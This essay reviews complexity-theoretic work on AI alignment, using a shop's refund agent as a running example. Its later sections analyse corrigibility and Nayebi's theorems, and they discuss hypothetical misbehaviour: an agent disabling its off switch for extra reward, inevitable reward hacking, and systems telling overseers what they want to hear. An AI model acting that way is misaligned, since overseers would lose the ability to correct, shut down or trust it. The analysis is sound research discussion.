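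Other results limit the input and then assume the worst within that limit. For example, a computer keeps some pages of data in a small, fast memory, and when it needs a page that isn't there, it has to discard another to make room. For any fixed discard rule, an adversary can arrange the requests so that every one misses. But real programs tend to return to pages they used recently. Suppose any n requests in a row involve at most about √n different pages. If the memory holds 10,000 pages, discarding the least recently used one then leads to misses on at most 1% of requests in the long run, even if an adversary picks the requests. I think this kind of result is the most promising model for alignment within a domain, because it allows for fraudsters as long as they can't get around the limit.

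Roughgarden also discusses clustering, or sorting data points into groups. The best grouping is NP-hard to find under almost every natural definition of "best", but simple algorithms usually find sensible groups in real data. This is possibly because the hard instances are those with no meaningful groups, where the answer doesn't matter. Researchers have supported this explanation by proving that the problem gets easier when small changes to the data don't change the best grouping. Assuming the same about alignment would be risky. Some refund claims are hard because they are close calls, where either decision may be acceptable, but others are hard because something unusual and serious has happened.

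### What such a result requires

These examples have four requirements in common.

1. The structure is present. The instances that actually come up have to be Horn formulas, or have small treewidth, or return to the same few pages.
2. People can recognise it. Anyone can see whether a clause is a Horn clause, but a small backdoor may exist without anyone being able to find it. Roughgarden says that many newer results rely on conditions that are plausible for real data but not necessarily easy to check.
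3. An algorithm uses it. The two-part clauses above are easy because a method follows their consequences, and a program that tried every combination would still take exponential time.
4. Nobody selects instances to break it. Smoothed analysis fails if an opponent can adjust the input after the noise, and the result about memory fails if a program can request pages in any order.

Solvers can succeed in practice without meeting the second requirement, but a guarantee given in advance depends on it. The fourth requirement matters more for alignment than for most of computer science. Roughgarden calls the assumption of an adversary a "rather paranoid and incoherent way to think about a computational problem", but he makes an exception for security. That exception covers a shop that pays out money based on what customers tell it.

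### Restrictions that don't help

Cognitive scientists have had a similar argument about the human mind. Under many of their theories, people solve problems that turn out to be NP-hard. Defenders often reply that people face only a restricted version of the problem or settle for an approximate answer. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2010), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, warn that neither reply is enough without a proof. A defender who appeals to the "relevant" inputs explains nothing without specifying which inputs those are, why they are relevant and why the problem is tractable for them.

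They illustrate this with satisfiability. Limiting clauses to two parts makes it easy to decide whether all the clauses can be true together. But if they can't, making as many of them true as possible is still NP-hard. Take the four clauses "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or b" and "not a or not b". Whatever values a and b have, exactly three of the clauses are true. In a large formula, the hard part is choosing which clauses to leave false, and shortening the clauses doesn't remove that choice. So a shop can quickly find out that its two-part rules conflict, but finding the decisions that break the fewest rules may be intractable. This is a problem for alignment, since people's wishes often conflict.

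Accepting an imperfect answer doesn't necessarily help either. As far as anyone knows, no tractable method can answer satisfiability questions correctly with a probability even slightly above one half, or make a chosen number of clauses true. But van Rooij and colleagues note that combining the two restrictions can work. Making a chosen number of clauses true is tractable if the clauses have two parts and the number is fairly small.

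Some problems remain hard even under restrictions that seem severe. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who wants to colour a map with three crayons so that no two neighbouring areas match. Deciding whether this is possible is NP-hard, even though the map is flat and there are only three colours.

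Rich and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to the theory that the mind consists of many specialised modules. According to this theory, each module is tractable because it uses only a little information and works in its own domain. But they proved that finding a set of modules that together act well enough is NP-hard, so the difficulty lies in designing the modules rather than running them. People who divide a broad task among narrow AI systems may face the same problem. But this proof is also a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that any particular division is hard to find. A company with separate departments for refunds and deliveries, for example, already has a division to start from.

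It also matters who chooses the domain. According to *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, researchers who can pick the environment can always find an easy method that does well in it. For example, guessing that the more famous competitor will win works well in a sport where fame closely tracks winning, but this doesn't show that people could find an equally good rule for an environment they hadn't chosen. Similarly, a developer who tries an AI system on 20 tasks and then announces that it is reliable on the best three has shown little about how reliable it will be on a customer's task.

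van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*, suggest a procedure for avoiding these mistakes. A theorist checks whether the problem is intractable, defines a restricted version with plausible limits, analyses whether that version is tractable, and starts again if it isn't. They compare a successful restriction to the conditions in which birds can fly. A bird copes with ordinary weather, and this ability doesn't tell us how it will do in an extreme storm. Likewise, a fast method for the restricted problem must give wrong answers to infinitely many instances of the general one, assuming that P and NP are different.

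### Whether the analogy holds for alignment

The same approach could work for alignment, at least in outline. Checking alignment in one environment is PSPACE-hard for the worst specifications. But someone could define a simpler class, such as policies that have few exceptions and whose rules each use only a few facts, and prove that checking an agent against a policy in that class takes polynomial time. The number of exceptions would then be a structural parameter, like the number of cities inside the ring.

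The main objection to applying complexity theory to alignment is that the theory starts from exact problem statements. A theorist defines what counts as an instance and what counts as a correct answer before asking how much work is needed. "Make the system behave as people intend" defines neither, so nobody can prove that a restriction has removed the source of the difficulty.

I think this objection is right, but it weakens the case for pessimism too. A theorem that alignment is intractable is also about a formal stand-in for alignment, and the real problem could be easier or harder.

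Stating a problem exactly lets us find out whether it is tractable, but doesn't make it easy. Most of the moral problems that Stenseke analyses are intractable, especially if the answer has to be the best possible one.

Cognitive scientists have the same trouble, since they understand an ability only informally until they write down the problem it solves. Van Rooij and colleagues say that when scientists revise that problem to make it tractable, it can be impossible to tell whether they have described the same ability better or switched to a different one. Similarly, a shop that replaces "treat customers decently" with rules about 20 facts gets a problem that a computer can solve, but may lose some of what it meant by decency.

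Some parts of alignment are exact enough for the analogy to hold:

- whether a set of written rules contains a contradiction, or whether an agent's written rules can ever break a written policy
- whether each step of a formal mathematical proof follows from the earlier ones
- whether a given neural network keeps its output within stated limits for a stated range of inputs
- whether an agent can avoid a forbidden outcome in an environment whose states and moves are all known
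- how much two parties must communicate to agree to within a stated error, if they can draw samples from their beliefs efficiently.

For each of these problems, researchers can look for structure and prove that it helps. They can't yet do this for whether a model would deceive its overseers, because they have no agreed definition of deception that a program could check. The same is true of whether a policy expresses what its owners really want, and of what people value in general.

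Most applications combine parts that can be specified exactly with parts that can't. For example, a shop can prove that its agent never approves a refund when the fact "the goods are faulty" is set to "no". But when a customer sends a photograph of a heater and a short complaint, another part of the system has to decide whether the heater is faulty. No formula defines the correct answer for every photograph, so the proof doesn't cover that decision.

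## How many values, people and situations an agreement can cover

The shop manager and her refund agent may each know things about a claim that the other doesn't, so they may have to share information before they agree about it. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, whose conference version came out in March 2026, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Aran Nayebi proves lower and upper bounds on how much communication agreement requires for any number of people, AI systems and values. He concludes that aligning AI to "all human values" is intractable, so people should pick small sets of values instead. If he is right, this is the most direct theoretical support for working within domains.

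### A conversation that ends in agreement

The framework extends a theorem that Robert Aumann proved in 1976. Two rational people start with the same beliefs and then learn different things. If each knows the other's current opinion, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end, their opinions must be equal. In 2005 Scott Aaronson worked out how long two such people have to talk before their opinions are probably close. Nayebi lets the participants start from different beliefs, and lets many of them discuss many matters. He uses six quantities:

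- M is the number of tasks. Each has one objective, a function f that gives every possible situation a score from 0 to 1. Helpfulness, honesty and privacy could be three objectives.
- N is the number of agents, counting people and AI systems together.
- D is the number of situations in the state space of one task.
- ε is the largest difference between two agents' expected scores that still counts as agreement.
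- δ is the probability of failure that they accept.
- ν is the prior distance, which measures how far apart two agents' beliefs are before they talk.

If each agent starts by assigning one probability to each situation, ν is the sum of the absolute differences between the agents' probabilities. Suppose the manager thinks 30% of claims are dishonest and the agent thinks 20% are. Then ν = |0.3 − 0.2| + |0.7 − 0.8| = 0.2.

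As an example of how messages work, suppose a refund is right only if the goods are faulty and still under guarantee, so f is 1 for that combination and 0 for the other three. The agent and the manager both start out thinking all four combinations are equally likely. The agent has a photograph showing a faulty heater, and the manager has a receipt showing a valid guarantee.

1. The agent's expected score is 0.5, and it announces this.
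2. The manager reasons that an agent with a photograph of a working heater would have announced 0. The heater must be faulty, so her expected score rises to 1, and she announces that.
3. The agent reasons that she could be certain only if the guarantee is valid. Its expected score rises to 1 as well.

Neither of them mentioned the photograph or the receipt, but each number ruled out situations that the listener had thought possible. Nayebi describes an agent's knowledge as a division of the state space into groups of situations that the agent can't tell apart. An informative message splits at least one of these groups into smaller ones.

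The agents have reached agreement when, for every task and every pair of agents i and k,

Pr(|E_i[f] − E_k[f]| ≤ ε) > 1 − δ,

where E_i[f] is the score agent i expects given everything it knows by then. In the main theorems the agents are ideal. They reason perfectly, calculate at no cost, tell the truth and receive every message intact. Nayebi makes these assumptions on purpose, because an agreement that is expensive for ideal agents should be at least as expensive for real ones.

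### The least that some agreements cost

His most general result is a lower bound. For some objectives and some initial beliefs, every possible method of reaching agreement needs at least

M · N² · log(1/ε)

bits, up to a constant factor.

The logarithm comes from the precision of the answer. Reporting a score to within about 0.01 means picking one of roughly 100 values, which takes log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 bits. The factor M appears because the tasks can be unrelated, in which case nothing the agents learn about one helps with the next. The factor N² comes from adding up the bits over all pairs of agents.

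With 10 agents and ε = 0.01, each objective requires 10² × 6.64 ≈ 664 bits, so five objectives require about 3,300 bits and a million require about 660 million. These figures leave out the constant, so they are useful only for comparison.

A computer can send 660 million bits, or 83 megabytes, in seconds, but people provide information much more slowly. A rating on a five-point scale carries at most 2.3 bits. If ten raters each gave one rating every ten seconds, they would need 24 minutes to cover five objectives and nine years without a break to cover a million objectives.

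The N² is less well supported than the rest of the formula, because one message can help several pairs agree at once. If nine people report to a chair and she sends the result back to each of them, they exchange 18 messages, although the ten of them form 45 pairs. Adding up the pairs therefore seems to count some communication more than once. If the group is humanity, with 8 billion people and one objective, the formula gives about 4 × 10^20 bits with N² but only 5 × 10^10 with N, or seven bits per person, which is about what an opinion poll collects. In *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, a post about this paper and a companion, Nayebi plays down the N² for a different reason. He argues that people mostly want AI systems to agree with them and don't care whether the systems agree with each other, so in practice the communication needed should grow with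 N. He regards M as the real bottleneck.

### When the number of situations matters

D doesn't appear in that bound at all. Nayebi gets it to appear by limiting the methods the agents may use.

Adding the mild requirement that the agents' beliefs end up no further apart than they started has little effect on the bound, which becomes M · N² · (ν + log(1/ε)). Here log(1/ε) is 6.6 and ν adds at most 1 to it.

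A stronger set of limits has a large effect. Each bit may change the relative probability of a message in two different situations by at most a fixed factor, say three, so that no short message can overturn an agent's beliefs. The agents must first bring their beliefs into line with a common starting point, by a particular set of equations, and only then discuss the objective. Their initial knowledge must also link all the situations in one chain that breaks if any link is removed. For some objectives and beliefs, such agents need at least

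M · N² · [D·ν + log(1/ε)]

bits, again up to a constant. Roughly, the agents have to reconcile their beliefs all along the chain, and because each bit has only a limited effect, the cost builds up with the length of the chain.

Nayebi also proves that ideal agents can always agree. They need at most on the order of

M·N²·D + M³·N⁷/(ε²δ²)

messages. The argument has four steps.

1. As long as the agents disagree, someone soon hears something surprising. If they pass messages along a network that connects them all, at most about N messages go by before at least one agent can split one of its groups of situations.
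2. This can't go on for ever. An agent that starts with all D situations in one group can split groups at most D − 1 times, after which it knows exactly which situation it is in. N agents can make at most N(D − 1) splits, so about N²·D messages are enough to give them a common starting point.
3. From there, their expected scores move like a random walk with steps of about ε, and since the scores have to stay between 0 and 1, the walk can't last long. Aaronson's earlier result then gives N⁷/(ε²δ²) further messages, where the high power of N comes mostly from making every pair agree at the same time.
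4. To keep the total chance of failure over M tasks below δ, the agents can allow each task only δ/M. This multiplies the second term by M² for each task, and by M³ for all of them.

The result is the same if the agents announce only "high", "medium" or "low" instead of exact numbers, which is closer to what human raters do.

Suppose that only five of the refund agent's 20 facts affect what the shop wants. Then D is 2^5 = 32 instead of 1,048,576. The table shows the results of the three formulas for five objectives and ten agents, with ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and ν = 0.1, ignoring constants.

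| Bound | All 20 facts matter | Only 5 facts matter |
|---|---|---|
| Needed in the hardest cases, whatever the method | 3,300 bits | 3,300 bits |
| Needed in the hardest cases, with the restricted methods | 52 million bits | 4,900 bits |
| Always enough | 5 × 10^15 messages | 5 × 10^15 messages |

The structure helps enormously in the second row but not in the other two. In the third row, the term with D falls from 524 million to 16,000, but the other term is so large that the total hardly changes. The term with D starts to dominate only above 10^13 situations, or about 44 yes/no facts. Nayebi describes his bounds as closely matched up to polynomial terms. This is true as the state space grows, but for a shop the leftover polynomial is nearly the whole bound, so the true requirement could lie anywhere in a very wide gap between the bounds.

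In a domain like refunds, the agents can also tell each other what they know, which none of the formulas take into account. If ten agents between them know all 20 facts, and each reads out its facts to the others, they exchange at most 200 bits per claim and everyone knows exactly which situation they are in. They can do this because the facts have names that everyone understands.

D is also a crude measure of structure because it only counts situations. A policy about 60 facts has D = 2^60 even if its rules connect the facts so simply that its treewidth is 2. This framework doesn't contain a better bound for such policies, though someone might prove one.

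In an early version of the work, Nayebi (2025) names two ways to make alignment more feasible: avoiding an explosion in the number of situations, and using scalable mechanisms for coordination. Finding out that only five facts matter is an example of the first, and appointing a chair is a simple example of the second. Avoiding the explosion depends on premise 3, because somebody has to know which five facts matter. If the shop is wrong and a sixth fact matters once in a thousand claims, the agents may agree perfectly about the 32 situations and still get that claim wrong.

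### Rare dangerous situations

Real agents can't calculate exact expectations over a million situations, so they have to estimate them from samples. Nayebi lets the agents look up the score of any situation and draw random situations according to another agent's initial beliefs. He then asks how many samples they need to notice where their beliefs differ.

The manager and the agent may need a great many samples if their beliefs differ only in one rare situation. Suppose the manager thinks that one claim in a million involves a heater that burns children, while the agent's beliefs leave such claims out. Nearly every sample looks the same under both sets of beliefs, so they need on the order of a million samples before the difference is likely to appear. In general, if the difference is ν, they need at least about 1/ν samples. Nayebi then lets the difference shrink as the number of situations,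 D, grows. Setting ν = e^(−D) gives a lower bound of e^D samples, which is about 8 × 10^13 for 32 situations and has more than 455,000 digits for 1,048,576 situations.

He concludes from this that reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way nobody intended, is inevitable in large state spaces. In a June 2026 talk on *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, he still named the size of the state space as the biggest concern for agents with limited computing power.

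The first part of the argument is sound, because people with a limited number of samples will miss some rare situations. But the exponential figure requires a situation so improbable that it will never come up by chance, and because no score is above 1, it has almost no effect on the average. Such a situation matters if the harm is far greater than the scale allows for, or if somebody like the fraudster deliberately looks for it. The theorem also doesn't show whether a system would exploit the gaps, since the system would have to find them and gain from them.

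Nayebi advises concentrating on the "safety-critical slices" of the state space instead of trying to cover everything evenly. Testers who already suspect that claims about injuries are dangerous can write a hundred of them in an afternoon, instead of waiting for them to turn up among a hundred million ordinary ones. Knowledge of the domain is therefore very useful. A shop that has sold heaters for thirty years knows most of the ways they hurt people, though it can't write test claims for a danger that nobody has thought of.

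### Two agents and an astronomical number of steps

Agreement is harder for limited agents, even without rare situations, because they have to interpret each other's messages. To understand why the manager said "0.4", the agent simulates how she could have arrived at that number, including how she interpreted the agent's previous message and how the agent interpreted the one before that. The agents sample at every level, so each extra message multiplies the work by a factor of B. For ε = 0.01, Nayebi's method needs B to be at least 4,000, so a ten-message conversation can take about 10^36 samples.

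His own example is as favourable as possible in most respects. There is one task, and there are two agents who start with the same beliefs. Their expected scores may differ by half the scale, and they may fail half the time. He also asks that an outsider who reads the conversation should have some difficulty telling them from perfect reasoners. His formula for the number of sampling and look-up steps then gives about

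10^(10^13.28),

a number with 19 trillion digits. The number of atoms in the observable universe has 80.

The figure is the same for 32 situations as for a million, because agents with a common starting point can skip the stage that depends on the number of situations, D. This guarantee is therefore useless even for a domain with one objective, two participants and a handful of situations.

However, the figure is an upper bound for one method, and nobody has shown that two agents need anything close to it. With 32 situations and common beliefs, they could agree by answering five yes/no questions. Nayebi's agents can't do that, because they have no explicit description of their beliefs or the objective and learn about both only through samples and look-ups. Current language models have roughly the same limitation, as do people judging whether a customer "seems honest".

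So a small domain isn't enough by itself. The agents also need a better method than simulating each other's simulations, and beliefs they can sample efficiently, since the formula multiplies everything by the time one sample and one look-up take. The shop has some advantage here. It may have 200,000 past decisions on file, from which a program can estimate in milliseconds what the manager would think of an ordinary claim. Nobody has such a file for human values in general, and even the shop's file contains very little about burns.

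### Whether "all human values" are intractable

The claim about all human values depends on the first lower bound, which is linear in M, so doubling the number of objectives doubles the minimum number of bits. Linear growth is tractable by the usual definition. The bound becomes unmanageably large only if the number of objectives does, as in Nayebi's example of a separate objective for every situation, which makes M about as large as D. For the refund agent, this would mean 1,048,576 objectives and about 700 million bits.

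People's values probably don't require a separate objective for every situation. Someone who thinks a shop should replace a faulty kettle almost certainly thinks the same about a toaster. If a few hundred objectives were enough to cover what people care about, the formula would give a few hundred thousand bits. If human morality consists mostly of exceptions, the number of objectives, M, could be enormous. The theorem gives the bits needed per objective, and the intractability comes from an assumption about M. Nobody has counted the objectives, and it isn't clear how one would, because the number depends on how finely people divide their values. For example, "be fair" may be one objective or ten thousand.

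Some bits are also easier to obtain than others. Developers train language models on trillions of words, many of them about what people approve of and resent. The lower bound still applies, because it counts all communication, including during training. But 660 million bits is very little compared with that much text, and most of the effort in the calculation above came from asking people one question at a time.

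The bound is also about the hardest instances, and the objectives and beliefs that people actually have may be easier. Nayebi addresses a different objection, that real people and AI systems aren't perfect reasoners. He says he assumes perfect reasoners deliberately, because if agreement is hard for them, then weaker reasoning, noise and dishonesty can only make it harder. That is a good answer about the agents, but it doesn't address the instances, because the theorem combines the best possible agents with the worst possible problem. Knowing the domain helps exactly when it rules out that problem.

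The framework also directly represents only disagreements about facts. Every agent has the same function f for a given task and can look up its value, so agents disagree only when they have different beliefs about the situation. Two people might know all the same facts about a claim but differ over whether a loyal customer deserves more leniency than a new one. One could treat "which of them is right" as another unknown fact, but no message about tracking numbers would settle it. The shop's owner can end such a dispute by deciding, but for human values at large, this may well be the main kind of dispute.

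Agreement doesn't guarantee safety either. Suppose a refund is right only if the code on the customer's receipt matches the code in the till. The agent sees only the receipt and the manager sees only the till, and each code is independently A or B with equal probability. Whichever code each of them sees, both expect a score of 0.5. They agree before communicating, and telling each other this expectation would give them no new information, yet half of the claims are wrong. Either of them could settle a claim by telling the other which letter they see.

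Nayebi's partial reply is that the objective doesn't have to be a general score. People can choose an f that marks the best action, so that the agents have to agree about what to do, or one that picks out rare disasters. This makes an agreement more useful, but the agents can still both be wrong. If both believe that a recalled heater is safe, they will agree to send the customer another one. The upper bounds also assume honest messages, so they don't cover a system that tells its overseers whatever they hope to hear.

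Nayebi is fairly hopeful, writing that his result "simply forces wise menu choices", and he expects the set of values to be small in many applications. His example is a coding agent, which has to write complete, documented, working code but doesn't have to solve morality. This fits premise 1, though the theorems don't show how large the difference is. They show only that more objectives require proportionally more work in the worst case, and that some methods require more work when the state space is larger.

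### A small set of values for every domain

Nayebi's post suggests both choosing values separately for each application and adopting a small set that nearly everyone could accept in all of them. The goal of the small set is corrigibility, which Nate Soares and colleagues described in 2015. A corrigible system lets people correct it or switch it off. It doesn't manipulate them into using the switch or leaving it alone, ensures that any systems it creates are also corrigible, and otherwise does its job.

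Nayebi divides this into five objectives, in order of priority:

1. Defer to people, by waiting for their approval.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid large or irreversible effects.
5. Do the task.

The order is strict, so an agent may consider a lower objective only to choose between actions that do equally well on the higher ones. The companion paper contains a proof that no single unrestricted reward can guarantee all of corrigibility. Suppose the agent in the shop earns one point for keeping its off switch working and a thousandth of a point for every claim it settles. If disabling the switch would let it settle 1,001 more claims, it would earn more by doing so. Raising the first reward to 100 points would only raise the number of claims needed to 100,001. With a strict order that puts the switch above claims, no number of extra claims would justify disabling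 it.

Nayebi proves that an agent with these five objectives behaves corrigibly in a mathematical game about an off switch, including over many rounds and when it can't observe everything. If the agent has learnt its objectives slightly wrong or plans imperfectly, the probability of failure grows in proportion to the errors. With five objectives, ten agents and ε = 0.01, the first lower bound is the 3,300 bits mentioned above.

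This target reduces M to five, but it doesn't reduce D, because a corrigible assistant still has to recognise an irreversible effect in any situation it meets. Nayebi accepts this, and proposes to train and test the five objectives mainly on situations where safety is at stake. A refund agent can have a small D as well as a small M, because it has three permitted actions and none of them affects its off switch.

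A commenter on the post doubts that strict priorities would work in a real agent. Almost every action slightly changes the probability of almost everything, so an agent that puts deference strictly first might spend all its effort raising the probability of deference from 99.9998% to 99.9999% and never issue any refunds. Nayebi replies that the first four objectives apply only to the next step. Waiting for approval fully satisfies the first one, whatever happens later, and only the task involves long-range plans. The commenter accepts that the mathematics works but says the challenge is to get an actual AI system that is short-sighted in the right ways. The theorem assumes an agent that already has these objectives and doesn't cover how to train one.

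### A trilemma for learning from human feedback

Most developers align language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developers train the main model to score well with the second one. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, claim that no system of this kind can have three properties at once:

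- Representativeness: the learned score is within ε of the average value that people in the whole population place on the system's behaviour.
- Tractability: the number of samples and the amount of computation grow only polynomially.
- Robustness: the average value stays above some minimum with probability at least 1 − δ when attacks, corrupted data or changed conditions disturb the system.

"The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment" argues that achieving both representativeness and robustness requires at least 2^d operations, where d is the number of dimensions of context. That is about 10^15 operations at d = 50, roughly where the paper says the computation becomes impractical. It also argues that developers currently give up representativeness by collecting 1,000 to 10,000 samples from people with similar backgrounds, when global coverage would take 10 to 100 million.

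This is much weaker evidence than Nayebi's theorems. Sahoo and colleagues write that they prove the trilemma, but they label the statement informal, give no proof of it, and refer to their own "complexity sketches" when they discuss limitations. Their definition of representativeness also doesn't fit the conclusion, because it requires only an accurate estimate of an average. For any one behaviour, a random sample of about 10,000 people is enough to estimate an average on a scale from 0 to 1 to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however large the population. A system could meet this definition and still treat a minority badly, since an average can be high while some people are miserable. The complaint about similar backgrounds is a good one, but it concerns who is sampled, and a bigger sample of the same kinds of people wouldn't fix it.

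As with the refund agent's table of cases, the effort required grows exponentially only if developers have to handle each context separately. Sahoo and colleagues suggest avoiding this growth in ways that amount to adding structure. Developers could aim for about 30 core values, such as human rights, instead of a million dimensions of cultural preference. They could defend against 100 realistic scenarios instead of 2^100 possible contexts, or break the problem into modules and check each one separately. For a few critical uses, such as medical diagnosis, they could accept the high level of effort.

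With ten agents and ε = 0.01, Nayebi's first bound falls from 660 million bits to about 20,000 when the number of values is cut from a million to 30. However, people whose preferences are among the 999,970 values left out may not consider this a solution. If a shop covers only refunds, its customers can take their other concerns elsewhere, but people have fewer alternatives when hundreds of millions of them use the same model for everything.

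## Writing down what is wanted within one domain

Nayebi's bounds depend on the number of objectives and take each objective as given, so his agents can look up how good a decision is. A shop that wants an agent to handle refunds doesn't start with such an objective, so somebody has to write down what counts as a good decision, or a program has to learn it from what people do.

### Narrow and ambitious value learning

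Paul Christiano's essay *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, preserved on Arbital, describes two extremes of what it could mean for an AI system to learn what someone wants. In ambitious value learning, the system learns what a person wants in the very long run. If she died tomorrow, it could go on pursuing her goals, and if humanity disappeared, it could rebuild the kind of civilisation people would have wanted. In narrow value learning, the system learns the smaller goals she is pursuing now, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. It may correct mistakes she would recognise, but it doesn't replace her short-term goals with very different ones, even if those would serve her deeper values better.

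Christiano doesn't see how to achieve the ambitious version even with an unlimited computer, because people give inconsistent answers to simple questions, such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's, and there may be no single fact about what they want. The system would also have to extend their answers to questions that hardly anyone has thought through, such as which creatures matter morally.

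The narrow version avoids most of this by requiring the system only to do as well as a human would where a person's wishes are vague or contradictory. This standard may be too low, because a clever machine could make much better plans than people can, and people will eventually want to use them. Christiano replies that a person has some present goals, such as gaining resources and staying in control of her AI systems, that are useful for almost anything she might want later. A system could use its full abilities to pursue these goals and leave her to decide what to do with the results. However, it would need a robust concept of "control", which it couldn't get from any single domain.

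Christiano's "narrow" also describes an agent's goals, not the situations it works in. An assistant that helps anyone with whatever they are doing this afternoon is a narrow value learner, but it is not limited to one domain. The refund agent has narrow goals and works in a single domain.

### What behaviour doesn't reveal

The shop could train a program on the manager's 200,000 past decisions instead of writing anything down, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that there is a limit to what the program can learn this way. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores every action in every situation by how much she wants it, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all her skills, habits and biases. An observer sees only her policy π = p(R), which is what she does in each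 situation.

The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. The planner that ignores R and always produces π proves this. A person's behaviour is therefore compatible with her wanting anything. Watching her for longer can't help, because the observer in this theorem already knows what she would do in every situation.

Suppose the manager pays valid claims and refuses the rest. Here are two explanations:

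- She wants customers to get what the shop owes them, and she always chooses the best way to achieve this.
- She wants customers not to get what the shop owes them, and she always chooses the worst way to achieve this.

Let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so the explanations (p, R) and (−p, −R) predict the same behaviour.

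Preferring simpler explanations does little to exclude the absurd one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function, and the absurd explanation adds only two minus signs to the sensible one. Other strange explanations are probably shorter, such as that the manager wants nothing and simply behaves as she does, or that she wants to do whatever she does. These require little more than a description of her behaviour, whereas a sensible explanation also has to describe her biases in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that such strange explanations are among the shortest in any programming language that expresses a few basic operations briefly. They argue only informally that the sensible explanation is longer.

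Opposite preferences can also both plausibly explain the same action. In one poker example, Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win the money, and judge from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confident play that his hand is stronger.

The theorem applies even to a domain as small as a shop with two kinds of claim. However, people who know the domain can add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what someone probably wants or how rational she is that nobody can derive from her behaviour alone. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and often agree. The shop's assumptions can be modest: the manager understands receipts, tries to pay valid claims, and answers honestly when someone asks why she refused one. With these assumptions,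 the 200,000 decisions become useful evidence. Inferring a person's values from her whole life would take a much more complete theory of human rationality.

These assumptions can be wrong, though. The most common one in machine learning is Boltzmann rationality, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. It takes the probability that a person chooses option c to be proportional to

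exp(β · U(c)),

where U(c) is the value she expects from the option and β measures how reliably she chooses well.

Suppose the manager approves half of all doubtful claims on weekdays, but 95% of them on Saturdays, when there is a queue and she has no time to check. With β = 1, a program that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that approving a doubtful claim is worth ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9 units more than denying it on Saturdays, and that the two are worth the same on weekdays. It concludes that the shop wants to be generous on Saturdays, and more Saturday data will only make it more confident. It will then approve every doubtful Saturday claim, even though it has time to check them.

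Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer to assume that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, an idea known as resource rationality. A decision the manager made in ten seconds is then weaker evidence of what she wants than one she considered for ten minutes. They think this assumption may get around the theorem, though Armstrong and Mindermann had thought it would be extremely difficult to put into practice. It should be easier in a shop, which can find out how long the queue was when she decided.

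### Standards that belong to a role

Even a correct list of the manager's preferences might be the wrong target. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the role should take part in agreeing on them. The refund agent would then do what a good refunds clerk does. If the manager has always given in to customers who shout, her conduct reveals a preference for paying them, but a refunds clerk's job description would not include paying customers because they shout.

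Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept numerical scores for narrow decisions without sharp dilemmas, such as buying groceries or planning a trip. People making these decisions are willing to trade quality against cost or time against comfort, so one number per option can represent what they want. This doesn't work for harder choices. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may think neither option is better without thinking they are equal, and a single score per option can't represent that.

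Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that developers already use role norms more than they admit. Developers usually ask the people who rate a language model's answers for training which answer is more helpful, more truthful or better at following instructions. The raters judge how good each one is as an answer, which may differ from what they want for themselves. A model trained on these ratings can guide behaviour in the same context but probably not in others. For a general-purpose assistant, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose the ideal of a good assistant, who respects people's autonomy, recognises that some choices are hard and may refuse to harm others. They don't think developers can reach this ideal by solving many narrow problems and combining the solutions.

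Role norms support premise 3, that people know a domain's structure and can use it, because much of the structure is already written down. Shops, for example, have consumer law, staff manuals and records of old disputes. But people wrote these for other people, and Stenseke points out that laws assume ordinary human abilities and rely on courts to interpret them in hard cases. A self-driving car can follow "do not harm others" largely by avoiding collisions, but a robot in a classroom might harm a child in many ways that the rule doesn't list.

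### Judging by rules or by consequences

The shop can tell its agent which actions to take or which outcomes to aim for. Stenseke collects results on how much computation various moral decisions require. The last column of the table applies these results to refunds.

| Decision | Difficulty in general | For one refund claim |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best of n actions whose results are known | About n steps | Three actions to compare |
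| Choose the best combination of n actions | About 2^n steps, and far more if the order matters | One action per claim |
| Work out the probability of a result from a network of causes | NP-hard, even approximately | Easy if the causes form a chain |
| Act as well as possible over a fixed period without seeing everything | Among the hardest problems in PSPACE | Arises only if claims affect each other |
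| Act as well as possible over an unlimited period without seeing everything | Undecidable | Arises only if claims affect each other |

With four possible actions there are 15 combinations, or 64 if the order matters. With 20 actions there are about a million, or 6.6 × 10^18 if the order matters. The refund agent avoids this because it takes only one of three actions on each claim. But it doesn't completely avoid the problems in the last two rows. Approving a doubtful claim today may attract more fraud next month, so an agent that aims for the best results over a year has to predict how fraudsters will respond.

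Rules about actions can be much easier to apply than rules about outcomes. Stenseke reports work by Lindner and colleagues on how hard it is to decide whether a plan is morally permissible. If permissibility depends on whether the actions themselves are wrong, the time needed grows only in proportion to the size of the problem. If the plan must avoid harm, the problem is among the hardest in coNP, and if it must meet a utilitarian standard, the problem is among the hardest in PSPACE.

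Stenseke still denies that rules are simpler in general. An agent can follow the rule "if X, do Y" in one step only if it can recognise X and Y is right whenever X occurs. Somebody has to ensure both beforehand. If the shop stored a decision for each of its 1,048,576 possible cases, the agent would find every answer instantly, but only because people had already filled in the table.

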